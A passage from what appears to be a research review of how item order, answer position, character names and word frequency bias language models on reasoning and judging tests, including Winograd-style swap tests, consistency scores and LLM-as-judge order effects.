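The results only partly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the bias shrinks considerably as models grow. The smallest model is clearly the worst, but with direct answers, Qwen3-235B (12.1 points) and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4 (8.1) have larger gaps than Qwen3-8B (6.6). There is stronger evidence that step-by-step answers reduce the bias. They cut the average gap over the eight models from 8.0 to 3.5 points, and only DeepSeek-V3.2 got worse. Its gap did shrink in its thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain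 of reasoning before answering.

Some models also have smaller gaps in English than in other languages. With step-by-step answers, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed below 4 points in all five languages.

A model's individual answers can be unstable even when the gap between positions is small. Hanna (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, measured the gap and the stability of answers on MMLU and a set of science questions. When Llama reasoned before answering, its accuracy on MMLU became much more even across positions, but it changed its answers to individual questions about as often as before, presumably because changes in opposite directions cancelled out in the totals. Li and colleagues report only totals, so their result shows that reasoning removes a general lean towards one position, but not whether it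 makes a model's answers independent of order.

The direction of the bias varies. Li and colleagues found that models generally did best when the right answer came first. In *SCOPE* (2025), which tested older models, the GPT and Llama families and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last.

In the usual multiple-choice design, option A always comes first and option D last, so a tester can't distinguish a preference for the letter "A" from a preference for the first position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the right answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D, but acknowledged that this method can't show whether they avoided the letter or the last position. A tester could separate the two by shuffling the letters independently of the positions.

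Model size seems to help less when models write the questions themselves. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), larger models still put the right answer in some positions far more often than in others. Reasoning versions spread the answers slightly more evenly, but DeepSeek-Reasoner was among the more biased models. Testers who use model-written questions should therefore shuffle the answer options.

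### The order of premises

The general statements in the Terry item are premises, so experiments that reorder premises are closer to S1 and S2 than experiments with answer options. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) wrote logic problems with invented words, such as "If fum, then wozz," and asked models for a complete proof. They presented each problem in five orders, ranging from the order in which the proof uses the rules to the reverse. With twelve rules, GPT-4-turbo gave a valid proof for 96.5% of problems in proof order and for 76% to 84.5% in the other four orders. The rate for Google's PaLM 2-L fell steadily from 88% in proof order to 57.5% in reverse.

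In this experiment, models did better when the rules came in a particular order, and no single position was best. The most common error was inventing a fact. Models tended to apply the rules in the order they appeared, and when the next rule did not yet apply, they often made up the missing fact.

Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences of 220 school mathematics problems, and GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. This drop probably overstates the typical effect, because they tried possible orders until a model failed, then based the rewritten problem on that order if the correct answer had not changed.

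The comparison closest to that of S1 and S2 is in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). Each item has a generic premise (such as "Birds fly") followed by a specific one (such as "Tweety is a bird"), and a second version reverses them. Without worked examples, putting the specific premise first usually helped. On one type of inference, it raised Code Llama 13B, an open model for programming, from 0% to about 80%, while GPT-4 Turbo got worse. An item set with only one of the two orders would have ranked these models quite differently. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the premises significantly reduced fallacies in most of the models tested, as it often does in people.

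The best evidence on newer models comes from *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026). Its problems describe a queue of 4 to 1,024 people through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob," and ask whether one of the two people at the ends is in front of the other. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Also rewording every statement ("Bob is behind Amy") lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5.

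The original statements were already in random order, so this test compares one random order with another. Average accuracy should barely change, even if order decides many individual answers, so a stable average doesn't show that premise order has stopped mattering. Chen and colleagues compared a helpful order with unhelpful ones, which is a much better way to find an effect.

Jiang and Zhai's experiment on reasoning effort is more informative, although its two versions of each problem differ in wording as well as order. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions in 79.2% of pairs without reasoning, 96.0% with low effort and 99.4% with high effort. In a separate set with queues of 2,048 people, which also mixed the two wordings differently, agreement at high effort was only 67%. Reasoning seems to remove most of the inconsistency only up to some length of problem.

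### Two texts side by side

Developers often have one language model compare the outputs of others, which allows a clean test of position bias. The tester shows the model the same two texts in both orders. If it picks the text shown first both times, or the text shown second both times, its choices are inconsistent. The tester can detect this without knowing which text is better.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the order of two summaries changes which one a model prefers, using summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The researchers first made all the summaries about the same length, because longer ones had been winning 74% of comparisons. Each of four models then compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the models had to choose one of the two summaries, they contradicted themselves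 on 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs.

Zarei and colleagues also changed the layout of the prompt. With the article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. With the article after the summaries, it picked the first in both orders for 7% and the second for 26%. DeepSeek-V3.1 therefore favoured the summary next to the article in both layouts, and this pattern held in seven of the eight combinations of model and layout. A tester who used only one layout would have reported a preference for either the first text or the last.

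The same lesson applies to the Terry item. In S1 to S4, the last candidate is next to both the gap and the fact that Terry is stronger than John. Putting the fact before the two general statements would separate nearness to the gap from nearness to the fact, because the first statement would then be next to the fact and the second next to the gap.

Layout may also explain why two other studies found opposite position biases in GPT-4o-mini. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the model gave contradictory judgments on 329 pairs of summaries, and in 273 of them it picked the second summary both times. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The second study is small, but a split this uneven would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.024).

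Newer models vary widely. In *BayesJudge*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs and picked the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 and almost no overall lean. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compared eight models on texts containing advertising, in two conditions. Most leaned towards the second version, Llama-4-Maverick leaned towards the first, and only GPT-5.4 had no detectable lean in either condition. So at least one recent large model has lost the general lean, although this result, like that of Li and colleagues, is about totals.

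Zarei and colleagues found that letting models answer "equal" when giving a simple overall preference increased inconsistency in six of eight cases, counting pairs that a model called equal in only one order. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, yet its inconsistency rose from 53% to 70% when the article came first. Without the "equal" option, having the models write an analysis of each summary before judging it on one criterion at a time lowered inconsistency in five of eight cases. Combining this method with the "equal" option cut inconsistency by 44% to 65% in all eight. Most of the reduction came from ties, since the models called more than half of the pairs equal in both orders and chose the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29%.

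Zarei and colleagues suggest that models fall back on position when they can't tell two summaries apart. This is plausible, but their evidence is weak. When models gave contradictory answers about a pair, its two summaries were hardly more similar to each other than those in other pairs. The study also has no comparison set of pairs with an obvious difference in quality, where the reliance on position should disappear if the explanation is right.

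### A cause with experimental support

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 autoregressive models, with up to 9 billion parameters, reading-comprehension questions with four options. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them.

The proposed explanation is causal attention. An autoregressive model's representation of each word can draw only on that word and the ones before it. If the options come first, the model represents them without any information from the passage, and has to compare them with the passage in a single step at the end.

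Several experiments support this. The accuracy gap between the two layouts was almost zero in BERT-type models, whose representations draw on the words on both sides. Autoregressive models were about as accurate with no passage as with the passage last, so they were hardly using it there. When Ok and Lee blocked the connections from the options back to the passage in the passage-first layout, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. Copying the options' representations from that layout into the passage-last one raised accuracy by 6 points, and repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2.

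They also checked two rival explanations. Five solved examples with the passage last added only about 3 points, which suggests that unfamiliarity with that layout was not the main problem. The models could also repeat the options at least as accurately in that layout as in the other, which suggests that they had not forgotten the options by the end of the passage.

This also gives a reason why step-by-step reasoning cuts the gap from 14.7 to 7.5 points. The words a model writes while it reasons come after both the options and the passage, so their representations can draw on both.

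In all four Terry schemata, the general statements come before the fact about the two people, so an autoregressive model represents "faster" and "slower" before it has any information about Terry. If the same mechanism is at work, putting the fact first should make the item easier, but none of these experiments tested this. Causal attention can't explain the 27 points that BERT-base gained in 2022, because BERT's attention is bidirectional. RoBERTa's is too, and its two sizes had opposite biases.

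## Names and the roles they fill

The words a test item uses to refer to two people can give away the answer. A name can carry associations from the training text, which is the source of name bias. A common noun can suggest a typical role. Teachers usually teach and students usually learn, so a model can work out who taught whom in "The teacher taught the student English" from the nouns, without using their order.

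Swapping the two people in a sentence tests whether a model is biased towards particular names or relies on typical roles. With Terry and John, both orders are equally typical, and a model biased towards Terry gets one version right and the other wrong. With the teacher and the student, the swapped sentence is "The student taught the teacher English," which is grammatical but unusual, and a model that relies on typical roles gets only that version wrong. Such a model can score 100% on a test that includes only the typical version of each sentence. A bias towards particular names mostly averages out over many random names, so reliance on typical roles distorts the results of an unbalanced test more.

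### The name swap of 2022

Weissweiler and colleagues found that swapping the names Terry and John (S4), which should not change the answer, changed between 1.07% (DeBERTa-base) and 4.33% (RoBERTa-large) of decisions, while swapping the adjectives changed at least 73% in every model. They concluded that the names caused almost no bias and left them out of their later attempts to correct for biases.

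That is a fair summary of this set of sentences, but it may not hold for others. A name can flip a decision only if the model associates it with one of the two candidate adjectives, and most random pairs of common names and adjectives, such as "Terry" and "louder," probably did not appear together in the training text.

The models' strong preferences for particular adjectives could hide an effect of names, just as they could hide an effect of order. The models may also never have kept track of the two people. They performed at about chance, and a model that ignores the names has a flip rate of zero in S4.

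The flip rates are averages over all the names. Each item uses two of the 33 names, so each name appears in about 6% of items. If one name flipped half of its items and the other 32 had no effect, the overall flip rate would be about 3%, well within the range that Weissweiler and colleagues found.

### Names that belong to somebody

Some names do have a strong effect, because the training text links them to one famous person. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) tested which word the largest version of GPT-2 predicted after texts ending in a first name. The model gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8% after "Donald" alone, 99.0% when the text mentioned a new report from CNN, and still 34.1% when it introduced a best friend called Donald. When the best friend was called Hillary, the model gave "Clinton" a probability of 46.5%.

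The training text made a large difference. Averaged over four kinds of prompt, the largest GPT-2, trained on web pages, completed the surnames of people in the news 44.7% of the time. The original GPT, trained on fiction, did so 5.3% of the time.

Ordinary names affected the models' text much less than famous ones. Shwartz and colleagues had each model continue "[name] is a" fifty times for each of many common names and a few famous ones. They then removed the names and trained a classifier to tell which of two names of the same gender a continuation belonged to. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.97 for Bernie and 0.92 for Donald on continuations from the largest GPT-2, but its average over all names was 0.55, little better than guessing. This supports the idea that the small S4 effect depends on the choice of common names.

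To test whether names change answers, Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 question templates about two people and filled them with pairs of names. They tested five models trained to answer questions about a passage. Swapping the names changed which person the model picked in 7.3% to 15.7% of cases, depending on the model. The rate also varied widely by name and template. For RoBERTa-large, it was 9.8% overall, but 34.6% for pairs that included "Hillary" and 31.2% in the five templates with the most changed answers. XLNet-base had the lowest rate but answered only 54.5% of the questions correctly, so a low rate does not show that a model is good at the task.

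Two other models, trained on a large collection of Winograd-style sentences called Winogrande, flipped their answers in only 2.5% and 0.2% of cases. Shwartz and colleagues suggest that Winogrande's many sentences about arbitrary people weakened the link between a name and its famous owner. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. If it is right, name bias depends on a model's later training as well as on the text it first learned from.

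### Emma, Janie and the consistency score

The twin sentences in a Winograd schema differ in one word, which reverses the answer. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018) added a different check, which keeps every word but swaps the two candidates. In one example, Emma did not pass the ball to Janie although "she" saw that Janie was open, and "she" refers to Emma. After the swap, Janie did not pass the ball to Emma, and "she" refers to Janie. A system that picked Emma because of the name will pick Emma again and be wrong.

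Some sentences stop making sense when the candidates are swapped. In one, Sam has broken his ankles and walks with crutches, and the swap would have him walking with ankles. Three native English speakers judged every swapped sentence, and Trichelair and colleagues kept the 131 that all three accepted, just under half of the standard 273 problems.

They then calculated a consistency score, the percentage of the 131 sentences for which the system changed its choice of candidate after the swap. The right answer always changes, so a system with perfect understanding scores 100%, one that always keeps the same name both times scores 0%, and one that guesses at random each time scores about 50%.

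The table shows five of the eight systems. For the language models, each candidate replaces the pronoun in turn, and the model's answer is the candidate that gives the more probable text. "Partial" scoring counts only the words after the inserted candidate, and "full" scoring counts the whole sentence. All figures are percentages of the 131 sentences.

| System | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, swapped | Consistency | Right on both |
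|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single language model | 54.96 | 54.20 | 56.49 | 32.8 |
| 14 language models combined | 63.36 | 53.43 | 44.27 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 117M, full | 54.20 | 54.20 | 26.72 | 17.6 |
| GPT-2 774M, partial | 67.94 | 61.83 | 63.35 | 46.6 |
| Knowledge Hunter | 58.78 | 58.78 | 90.07 | 53.8 |

The last column, the paired accuracy, follows from the other three. When a system changes its choice of candidate, it is either right both times or wrong both times. When it keeps its choice, it is right exactly once. Adding the two accuracies therefore counts the sentences it got right twice two times over, and the ones where it kept its choice once. With $U$ and $S$ for the accuracies on the original and swapped sentences and $C$ for the consistency, all as shares,

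$$\text{paired accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(U + S + C - 1).$$

Trichelair and colleagues emphasise the fall in accuracy after the swap, such as the drop from 63.36% to 53.43% for the 14 combined models. They suggest that the combination had overfitted, meaning that it suited the particular test sentences better than the task. Overfitting is more likely because the challenge has no separate sentences for adjusting a system. But the drop is only 13 sentences. The combination got only the original version right for 43 sentences and only the swapped version right for 30, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in six.

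The consistency score is much better evidence than accuracy. The 14 combined models stuck to the same candidate after the swap on 56% of sentences, slightly more often than random guessing would. GPT-2 117M with full scoring did so on 73% of sentences, yet its accuracy was exactly the same before and after the swap because its preferences happened to be right equally often in both versions.

Consistency proves little without accuracy, as the Knowledge Hunter illustrates. This rule-based system gathers evidence for each reading from search engines, using queries built from the sentence without its candidates. Swapping the candidates therefore cannot change its reasoning, so it is 100% consistent by definition. The table lists 90.07% because the system guesses when it finds no evidence, and half of those guesses come out inconsistent. This implies it guessed on about 26 sentences. On the other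 105 it was perfectly consistent, but it was right both times on 61% and wrong both times on 39%.

Its paired accuracy of 53.8% is the highest in the table, but only slightly above the 50% expected from a system that ignores names and flips one coin for each pair of sentences. That system would be perfectly consistent, because it would get both versions right or both wrong. A rule that always chooses the first person mentioned would also be perfectly consistent, since the first person changes with the swap. A high consistency score therefore rules out reliance on the names, but not on other shortcuts.

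The swap also cannot test nouns with typical roles if it produces nonsense. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators," "predators" fits lions so much better than zebras that the rest of the sentence hardly matters. Trichelair and colleagues looked for such cases separately by having three annotators read only the two candidates and the clause with the pronoun, and mark sentences where one candidate fitted much better. All three agreed on 37 sentences.

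All the language models did much better on the 37 sentences with such a link than on those without. GPT-2 774M with partial scoring, for example, was right on 91.9% of the 37 and 65.7% of the others. The Knowledge Hunter, which ignores the candidates, scored 50.0% on the 37. All these systems are long out of date, but the consistency score applies to any system that has to choose between two people.

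### Nine constructions and four kinds of noun

*CxMP*, a test set Oba and Sugawara published in February 2026, applies the swap to many more sentence patterns and deliberately includes unusual sentences, such as the one in which the student teaches the teacher. Each of its about 43,000 items has a sentence followed by a correct and an incorrect statement about its meaning. In the table, N1 and N2 stand for the two people.

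| Construction | Example | What the follow-up statements test |
|---|---|---|
| Let alone | He can't help N1, let alone N2. | Helping N2 is harder; helping N1 is easier |
| Causative "with" | N1 covered N2 with a coat. | N1 provided the coat; N2 received it |
| "Way" | N1 pushed his way into the room. | He was moving; it took effort |
| Comparative correlative | The harder you work, the stronger you become. N1 works harder than N2. | N1 becomes stronger |
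| Conative | N1 kicked at the ball. | Unclear if the kick succeeded; unclear if it affected the ball |
| Ditransitive | N1 bought N2 a gift. | N1 gave it; N2 received it |
| Caused motion | N1 pulled N2 out of the water. | N1 did the moving; N2 got moved |
| Resultative | N1 pushed N2 awake. | N1 caused the waking; N2 woke |
| Intransitive motion | N1 ran into N2. | N1 moved; N2 was the goal |

Seven of the nine sentence types involve two people and have swapped versions. The "way" and conative sentences have no swapped versions. Instead, half of the conative items use an ordinary sentence such as "N1 kicked the ball", where the right answer is that the kick succeeded.

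The four kinds of noun make the sentences progressively less natural and more controlled. Common nouns such as "teacher" sound most natural but are associated with typical roles. Male and female first names, drawn from the most popular baby names of each decade since 1950, remove most of these associations, but one name may still appear more often than another as the giver of something. Labels such as "Name B" have the fewest associations, but a small model may struggle with them simply because they are so rare in ordinary text.

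GPT-5 wrote the sentences by filling in templates. The researchers discarded those that a language model classified as unacceptable, and kept only items where the model also classified the follow-up statement as matching the sentence. This probably raises GPT-5's own score on the test, because the filter removed many of the items on which a similar model's answer would differ from the intended one.

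Three native English speakers checked each item. Their majority answer matched the intended one on 96.65% of items, and all three agreed on 83.59%. The majority was right on 97% of the "let alone" items, but all three people agreed on only 66%, so these items were harder than the majority accuracy suggests.

GPT-5 did much better than Llama-3.1 70B, which failed some constructions entirely, but their scores are not fully comparable because GPT-5 was tested with prompts and Llama was scored from its probabilities. Comparisons among the open models are more direct. In Pythia, a family of ten models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, scores on most constructions began to rise at around 1.4 billion parameters, but scores on "let alone" and the comparative correlative improved only in the largest models.

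Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, helped the Llama models with patterns that assign roles to people, such as "N1 bought N2 a gift," but lowered their scores on "let alone" and the comparative correlative. So a chatbot can be better than its untuned version at working out who gave what to whom, but worse at comparisons.

### How shortcuts come and go during training

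Many mid-sized models scored very high on one question about a construction and very low on the other, which suggests they relied on a shortcut. To see when shortcuts develop, Oba and Sugawara measured two kinds of bias in versions of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of training.

The switch bias is the difference between the average scores on the original and swapped sentences. The variant bias is the difference between the average scores on the two questions, such as who provided the receipt and who received it. The table shows the answer each of three shortcuts produces for each question in each version of a sentence about two people.

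| Shortcut | Who gave or taught? Original | Who gave or taught? Swapped | Who received or learned? Original | Who received or learned? Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical roles (the teacher teaches) | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| First person mentioned | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| A liking for one name | right | wrong | wrong | right |

All three score 50% over the four cells, while a competent model gets all four right. Relying on typical roles produces a large switch bias, and choosing the first person produces a large variant bias.

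A model with a bias toward particular names will average about the same on original and swapped sentences, even if it chooses by name every time. This is because Oba and Sugawara chose the names at random, so the favoured name comes first in about half of the original sentences and second in the other half. To detect this shortcut, a tester has to count decision flips or calculate the consistency score item by item. In practice, the switch bias therefore detects reliance on typical roles, which fits the finding that it was clearest for common nouns.

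Both biases were low early in training, rose, and then gradually fell towards the end. Oba and Sugawara propose that the model first answers at random, then learns shortcuts, and finally learns to use the sentence. Accuracy rose over the same period, which supports this explanation, because a bias of zero alone doesn't distinguish understanding from guessing.

The variant bias affected more kinds of noun and was clearest for labels such as "Name B." Oba and Sugawara suggest that unfamiliar labels confuse the model, which then relies on nearby words. They did not test this explanation, but the result is a good reason to be careful about using labels as a neutral baseline, since removing a name's associations can make a model rely more on position.

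### Invented words

A more drastic way to remove associations is to replace the words with invented ones. Oba and Sugawara took the idea from Edward Kako, who asked people in 2006 what they inferred from sentences such as "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax." Their judgments largely matched the meanings linguists assign to these sentence patterns, even though the nouns and verbs were meaningless.

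Oba and Sugawara replaced the content words in four of their constructions (ditransitive, resultative, caused motion and intransitive motion) with made-up words that look like English, generated by the program Wuggy. They kept words such as "the" and endings such as "-ed," so the pattern of each sentence remained visible.

Llama-3.1 70B's scores dropped sharply in all four constructions but stayed slightly above chance. The drop was smaller for the two motion constructions, which kept a preposition such as "into" after the replacement. Much of the model's success on the ordinary sentences must therefore have depended on the content words.

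The earlier success is still real, because a verb such as "buy" contributes to the meaning of a sentence about a gift, and a competent reader uses it too. Oba and Sugawara also acknowledge that invented words are unnatural input and may make a model look worse than it is. They contrast the model with people, but Kako's participants did a different task, and nobody has reported how people do on these items.

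Some evidence suggests that models represent roles but use them less than people do. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared four models' internal representations of pairs of sentences. People judge two sentences as more alike when the same person performs the action in both. In the models, overall similarity depended on whether the sentences shared a grammatical structure, and who acted on whom made no clear difference.

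Denning and colleagues did find that some attention heads, the components that pass information from one word's representation to another's, carried information about who did what, regardless of grammatical structure. But this information only weakly influenced the model's representation of the sentence as a whole. That would fit a model that gets roles right when the nouns help and loses them when the nouns are misleading or meaningless.

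### New names for current models

Models prefer some names to others even when nothing in the sentence settles the choice. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models that run on a user's own computer fill a blank with one of two first names, and collected 300,000 answers. The models preferred names that were older, more popular, white and less stereotypically male. Gender mattered most, followed by age, popularity and race. The preferences also depended heavily on the sentence, so a tester who checks a set of names in one sentence pattern can't assume the results will hold in another.

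When the text settles the answer, changing the names often makes little difference. Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, rewrote 248 school mathematics problems in nine languages, each in five new versions. Averaged over the languages, new names lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3.0 Pro from 90.2% to 89.1% and that of GPT-4.1 from 79.5% to 79.1%. New numbers lowered it much more, to 86.2% for Gemini and 65.9% for GPT-4.1. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), changing names or numbers lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy by only 1.3 points when it reasoned step by step, and the model failed 1.8% of the problems it had previously solved.

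 That experiment, *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, did not separate the two kinds of change, so names alone probably cost even less.

Mathematics problems are an easy case because the names only distinguish people and the answer is a number. In the blank-filling task, the model chooses between the names, so even a very slight preference for one decides the answer. The sentences about Emma and Janie and most items in *CxMP* also require a choice between names, so results from mathematics are a poor guide to them.

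Names matter more when they come from a text the model has memorised. *OWL* (2025) tested whether models could identify a book from a passage. When the researchers masked the character's name, accuracy fell from 63.8% to 33.6% for English passages and from 47.2% to 13.3% for published translations. If a test of understanding uses a well-known story, a model may therefore be answering from memorised information about the characters.

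Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, checked for this in a test of whether models notice hostility behind polite words. The test uses scenes from the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace* and multiple-choice questions about, for example, what a speaker really intends. The researchers replaced the characters' names, aliases and any titles that contained a name with pseudonyms, using two separate sets, and kept the dialogue and relationships. They dropped 17 items that depended on a name or that they could not fix, which left 508. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the models' reasoning mode switched off.

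| Model | Original names | First renaming | Second renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.91 | 58.07 | 58.27 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on commentary about the drama | 63.39 | 64.17 | 63.98 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.81 | 56.69 | 59.84 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.50 | 52.36 | 52.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.22 | 32.09 | 32.87 |

Qwen3.8-Max lost almost ten points with either set of pseudonyms, enough to drop from first place to third on average. Part of its original score probably came from training text about these characters. The small model that Kang and colleagues trained on expert commentary about the drama lost no points, although its training had used the original names.

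The losses of the other three models are less certain. They average 3.5 to 3.8 points, or about 19 items, and DeepSeek's two renamed scores differ by 3.2 points. A tester who used only one set of pseudonyms could have measured DeepSeek's loss as either two points or five.

*STAGE* (2026) ran a similar experiment with 5,010 questions about 151 screenplays. Replacing the characters' names had weak and uncertain effects on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether the models received relevant scenes or only the question. The largest declines were on questions about characters and their motives, the kind that Kang and colleagues ask. The effects may be weaker than in Kang and colleagues' study because the two studies used different models. The material could also explain the difference, since Kang and colleagues used a single drama that fans have discussed at length, while the 151 screenplays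 probably include many that models know less well.

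## Adjective frequency and how to correct for it

In all eight models that Weissweiler and colleagues tested, swapping the adjectives flipped far more decisions than swapping the names or the general statements.

A model's probability for a word depends on how common the word is in general and on how well the passage fits it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior expectation with evidence, separates the two. With $C$ for the passage around the gap,

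$$\frac{P(\text{faster}\mid C)}{P(\text{slower}\mid C)}=\frac{P(\text{faster})}{P(\text{slower})}\times\frac{P(C\mid\text{faster})}{P(C\mid\text{slower})}.$$

Suppose "faster" is ten times as common as "slower" in a model's training text, and a passage where "slower" is correct provides four-to-one evidence for it. The model will still rate "faster" 2.5 times as probable. It will prefer "faster" in every passage where the evidence for "slower" is weaker than ten to one.

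When a passage leaves the answer open, a good predictor of text should favour the more common word, so this preference isn't a fault in itself. But the passage about Terry and John settles the answer. A model that fully used it would have a second ratio in the thousands or millions, which no realistic difference in word frequency could outweigh. A vocabulary bias therefore decides the answer only when a model gets little information from the passage.

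### The results of S3

In S3, the correct word is "slower", and it is in the same position as the correct word in S1. The table shows the eight models' results as percentages of items.

| Model | S1 accuracy | S3 accuracy | Flips from S1 to S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 37.65 | 38.04 | 75.69 |
| BERT-large | 36.85 | 36.46 | 73.31 |
| RoBERTa-base | 61.60 | 62.21 | 76.18 |
| RoBERTa-large | 55.71 | 55.36 | 79.47 |
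| DeBERTa-base | 49.72 | 50.28 | 99.66 |
| DeBERTa-large | 50.88 | 50.58 | 94.83 |
| DeBERTa-XL | 47.73 | 47.90 | 89.28 |
| DeBERTa-XXL | 47.34 | 47.57 | 82.09 |

A flip here means that the model picked the same word even after the passage's statements about strong and weak people were reversed. DeBERTa-base did so on all but about one item in 300.

BERT-base chose the same word in S1 and S3 on 75.69% of items, which made it right in exactly one of the two. The two accuracies also add up to exactly 75.69%, so it was wrong in both schemata on the remaining 24%, where it changed its word. Being wrong in both means choosing the candidate nearest the gap each time. Every answer BERT-base gave in these two schemata therefore fits one of two rules that ignore meaning, "same word" or "nearest word", and the same is true of BERT-large.

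This problem is not visible in the table's accuracies, where S1 and S3 never differ by more than 0.61 points. A model that always predicts the same word for both schemas is right on S3 exactly where it was wrong on S1, so its two accuracies add up to 100%, as DeBERTa-base's do. If S1 accuracy is near 50%, S3 accuracy must be too. DeBERTa-base's S1 accuracy was near 50% because the 2022 set uses many adjectives, and the word the model favoured happened to be correct in about half of the items. A set built only from "faster" and "slower" would have made the problem obvious, with a score near 100% on one schema and near 0% on the other.

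### Single words and combinations of words

S3 can't show whether a model favors "faster" in every sentence or has learned that "faster" tends to follow "stronger". The difference affects which corrections can work, because counts of single words capture only the general preference.

Good evidence on this comes from a related question, the order of two adjectives before a noun. English speakers prefer "large wooden box" to "wooden large box", though both are grammatical. In *Black Big Boxes*, Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024) collected 9,396 sentences with two such adjectives and checked whether models gave the original order a higher probability than the swapped one. Pythia-12b did so for 88.1% of the phrases on their own and 91.7% with the preceding text included.

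Pythia's training text is public, so Jumelet and colleagues could compare the model with simple counting rules. Putting the more frequent adjective first matched the original order only 55.2% of the time, little better than chance. Choosing the order in which the two adjectives appeared more often in the training text matched it 86.8% of the time, almost as often as the model did.

Counts from the training data only partly explain the models' preferences. The models generalised to adjective pairs that did not occur in training, and the surrounding sentence shifted their preferences, as it does for people ("Take a WOODEN large box, not a plastic one"). Pythia's preferences formed within about the first 1.5% of training. Four newer open models, including OLMo3-7b and Qwen3-8b, scored between 89.0% and 90.6%, so the pattern isn't specific to Pythia.

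Nobody has run the same counts for "stronger" and "faster" in the 2022 test. If word pairs matter as much there as they do for adjective order, much of the vocabulary bias is a bias towards word combinations rather than single words.

Negating one of two opposites raises a further difficulty. "He is not tall" suggests that he is fairly short, but "He is not short" suggests much less strongly that he is tall. Hénot-Mortier, in *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused*, tested whether models reflect this asymmetry, using 107 pairs of antonyms in sentences such as "He is not tall. She too is short" and "He is not short. She too is tall." The first example should be more natural, because "too" fits only if the first person is understood to have the same property as the second.

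GPT-2, BERT and XLNet gave the first kind of sentence a higher probability, as people's judgments would predict. RoBERTa showed no significant difference. Hénot-Mortier concludes that differences in frequency may explain part of the contrast, and that the models failed to meet more basic expectations about how "not" reverses an adjective. Using the same two adjectives in both sentences doesn't guarantee that frequency cancels, presumably because a word's frequency depends on where it appears. For example, "not tall" may be a more common phrase than "not short".

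Related words elsewhere in a sentence can also raise the probability that a model gives to a word that makes no sense there. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared unlikely but possible sentences, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", with impossible ones, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake". Of the two final words, only "brake" is related to cars. They tested 35 open models on 154 English pairs, and also tested the models trained on Chinese on 57 Mandarin pairs. In this comparison, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time.

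The models did much better when the impossible word was also unrelated to the rest of the sentence ("stamp" instead of "brake"), so they were sensitive to impossibility, but the relation between "brake" and "car" outweighed it. In the Pythia family, performance on the other comparisons rose with training and was generally best in the larger models, but performance on the "brake" comparison never rose above chance at any model size. None of these models had instruction tuning, so the result may not carry over to current chatbots.

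Michaelov and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted whether each answer was right from how related, how typical and how frequent the two words were. With the other factors held constant, a right answer was more likely when the possible word was more frequent and less likely when the impossible word was. The researchers call frequency a possible confound that later work should study.

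The same influence can affect the Terry item. "Stronger" and "faster" are both associated with sport, so a model that responds to that association will lean towards "faster" after "Terry is stronger than John", even if the general statements have just ruled it out.

### Several words for one answer

A model can also prefer one candidate because other words take probability away from its rival. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. A surface form is a particular string of words, and one idea usually has several. A model's probabilities over all strings must add up to 1, so each string that expresses an idea leaves less for the others. A multiple-choice test lists only one of the strings for each idea.

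Holtzman and colleagues' main example starts with "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations. GPT-3 gave the first a higher probability, although bars usually close because it is late. When they replaced "it was 3 AM" with "it was 3:30AM", which is just as good an answer, the log-probability fell from about −16 to about −20. If these are natural logarithms, the "3:30AM" version is roughly 55 times less probable than the "3 AM" version.

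They then reversed the test and measured the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so" and after "It was 3:30AM so". Both log-probabilities were about −12, because the scored string was the same and only the context changed.

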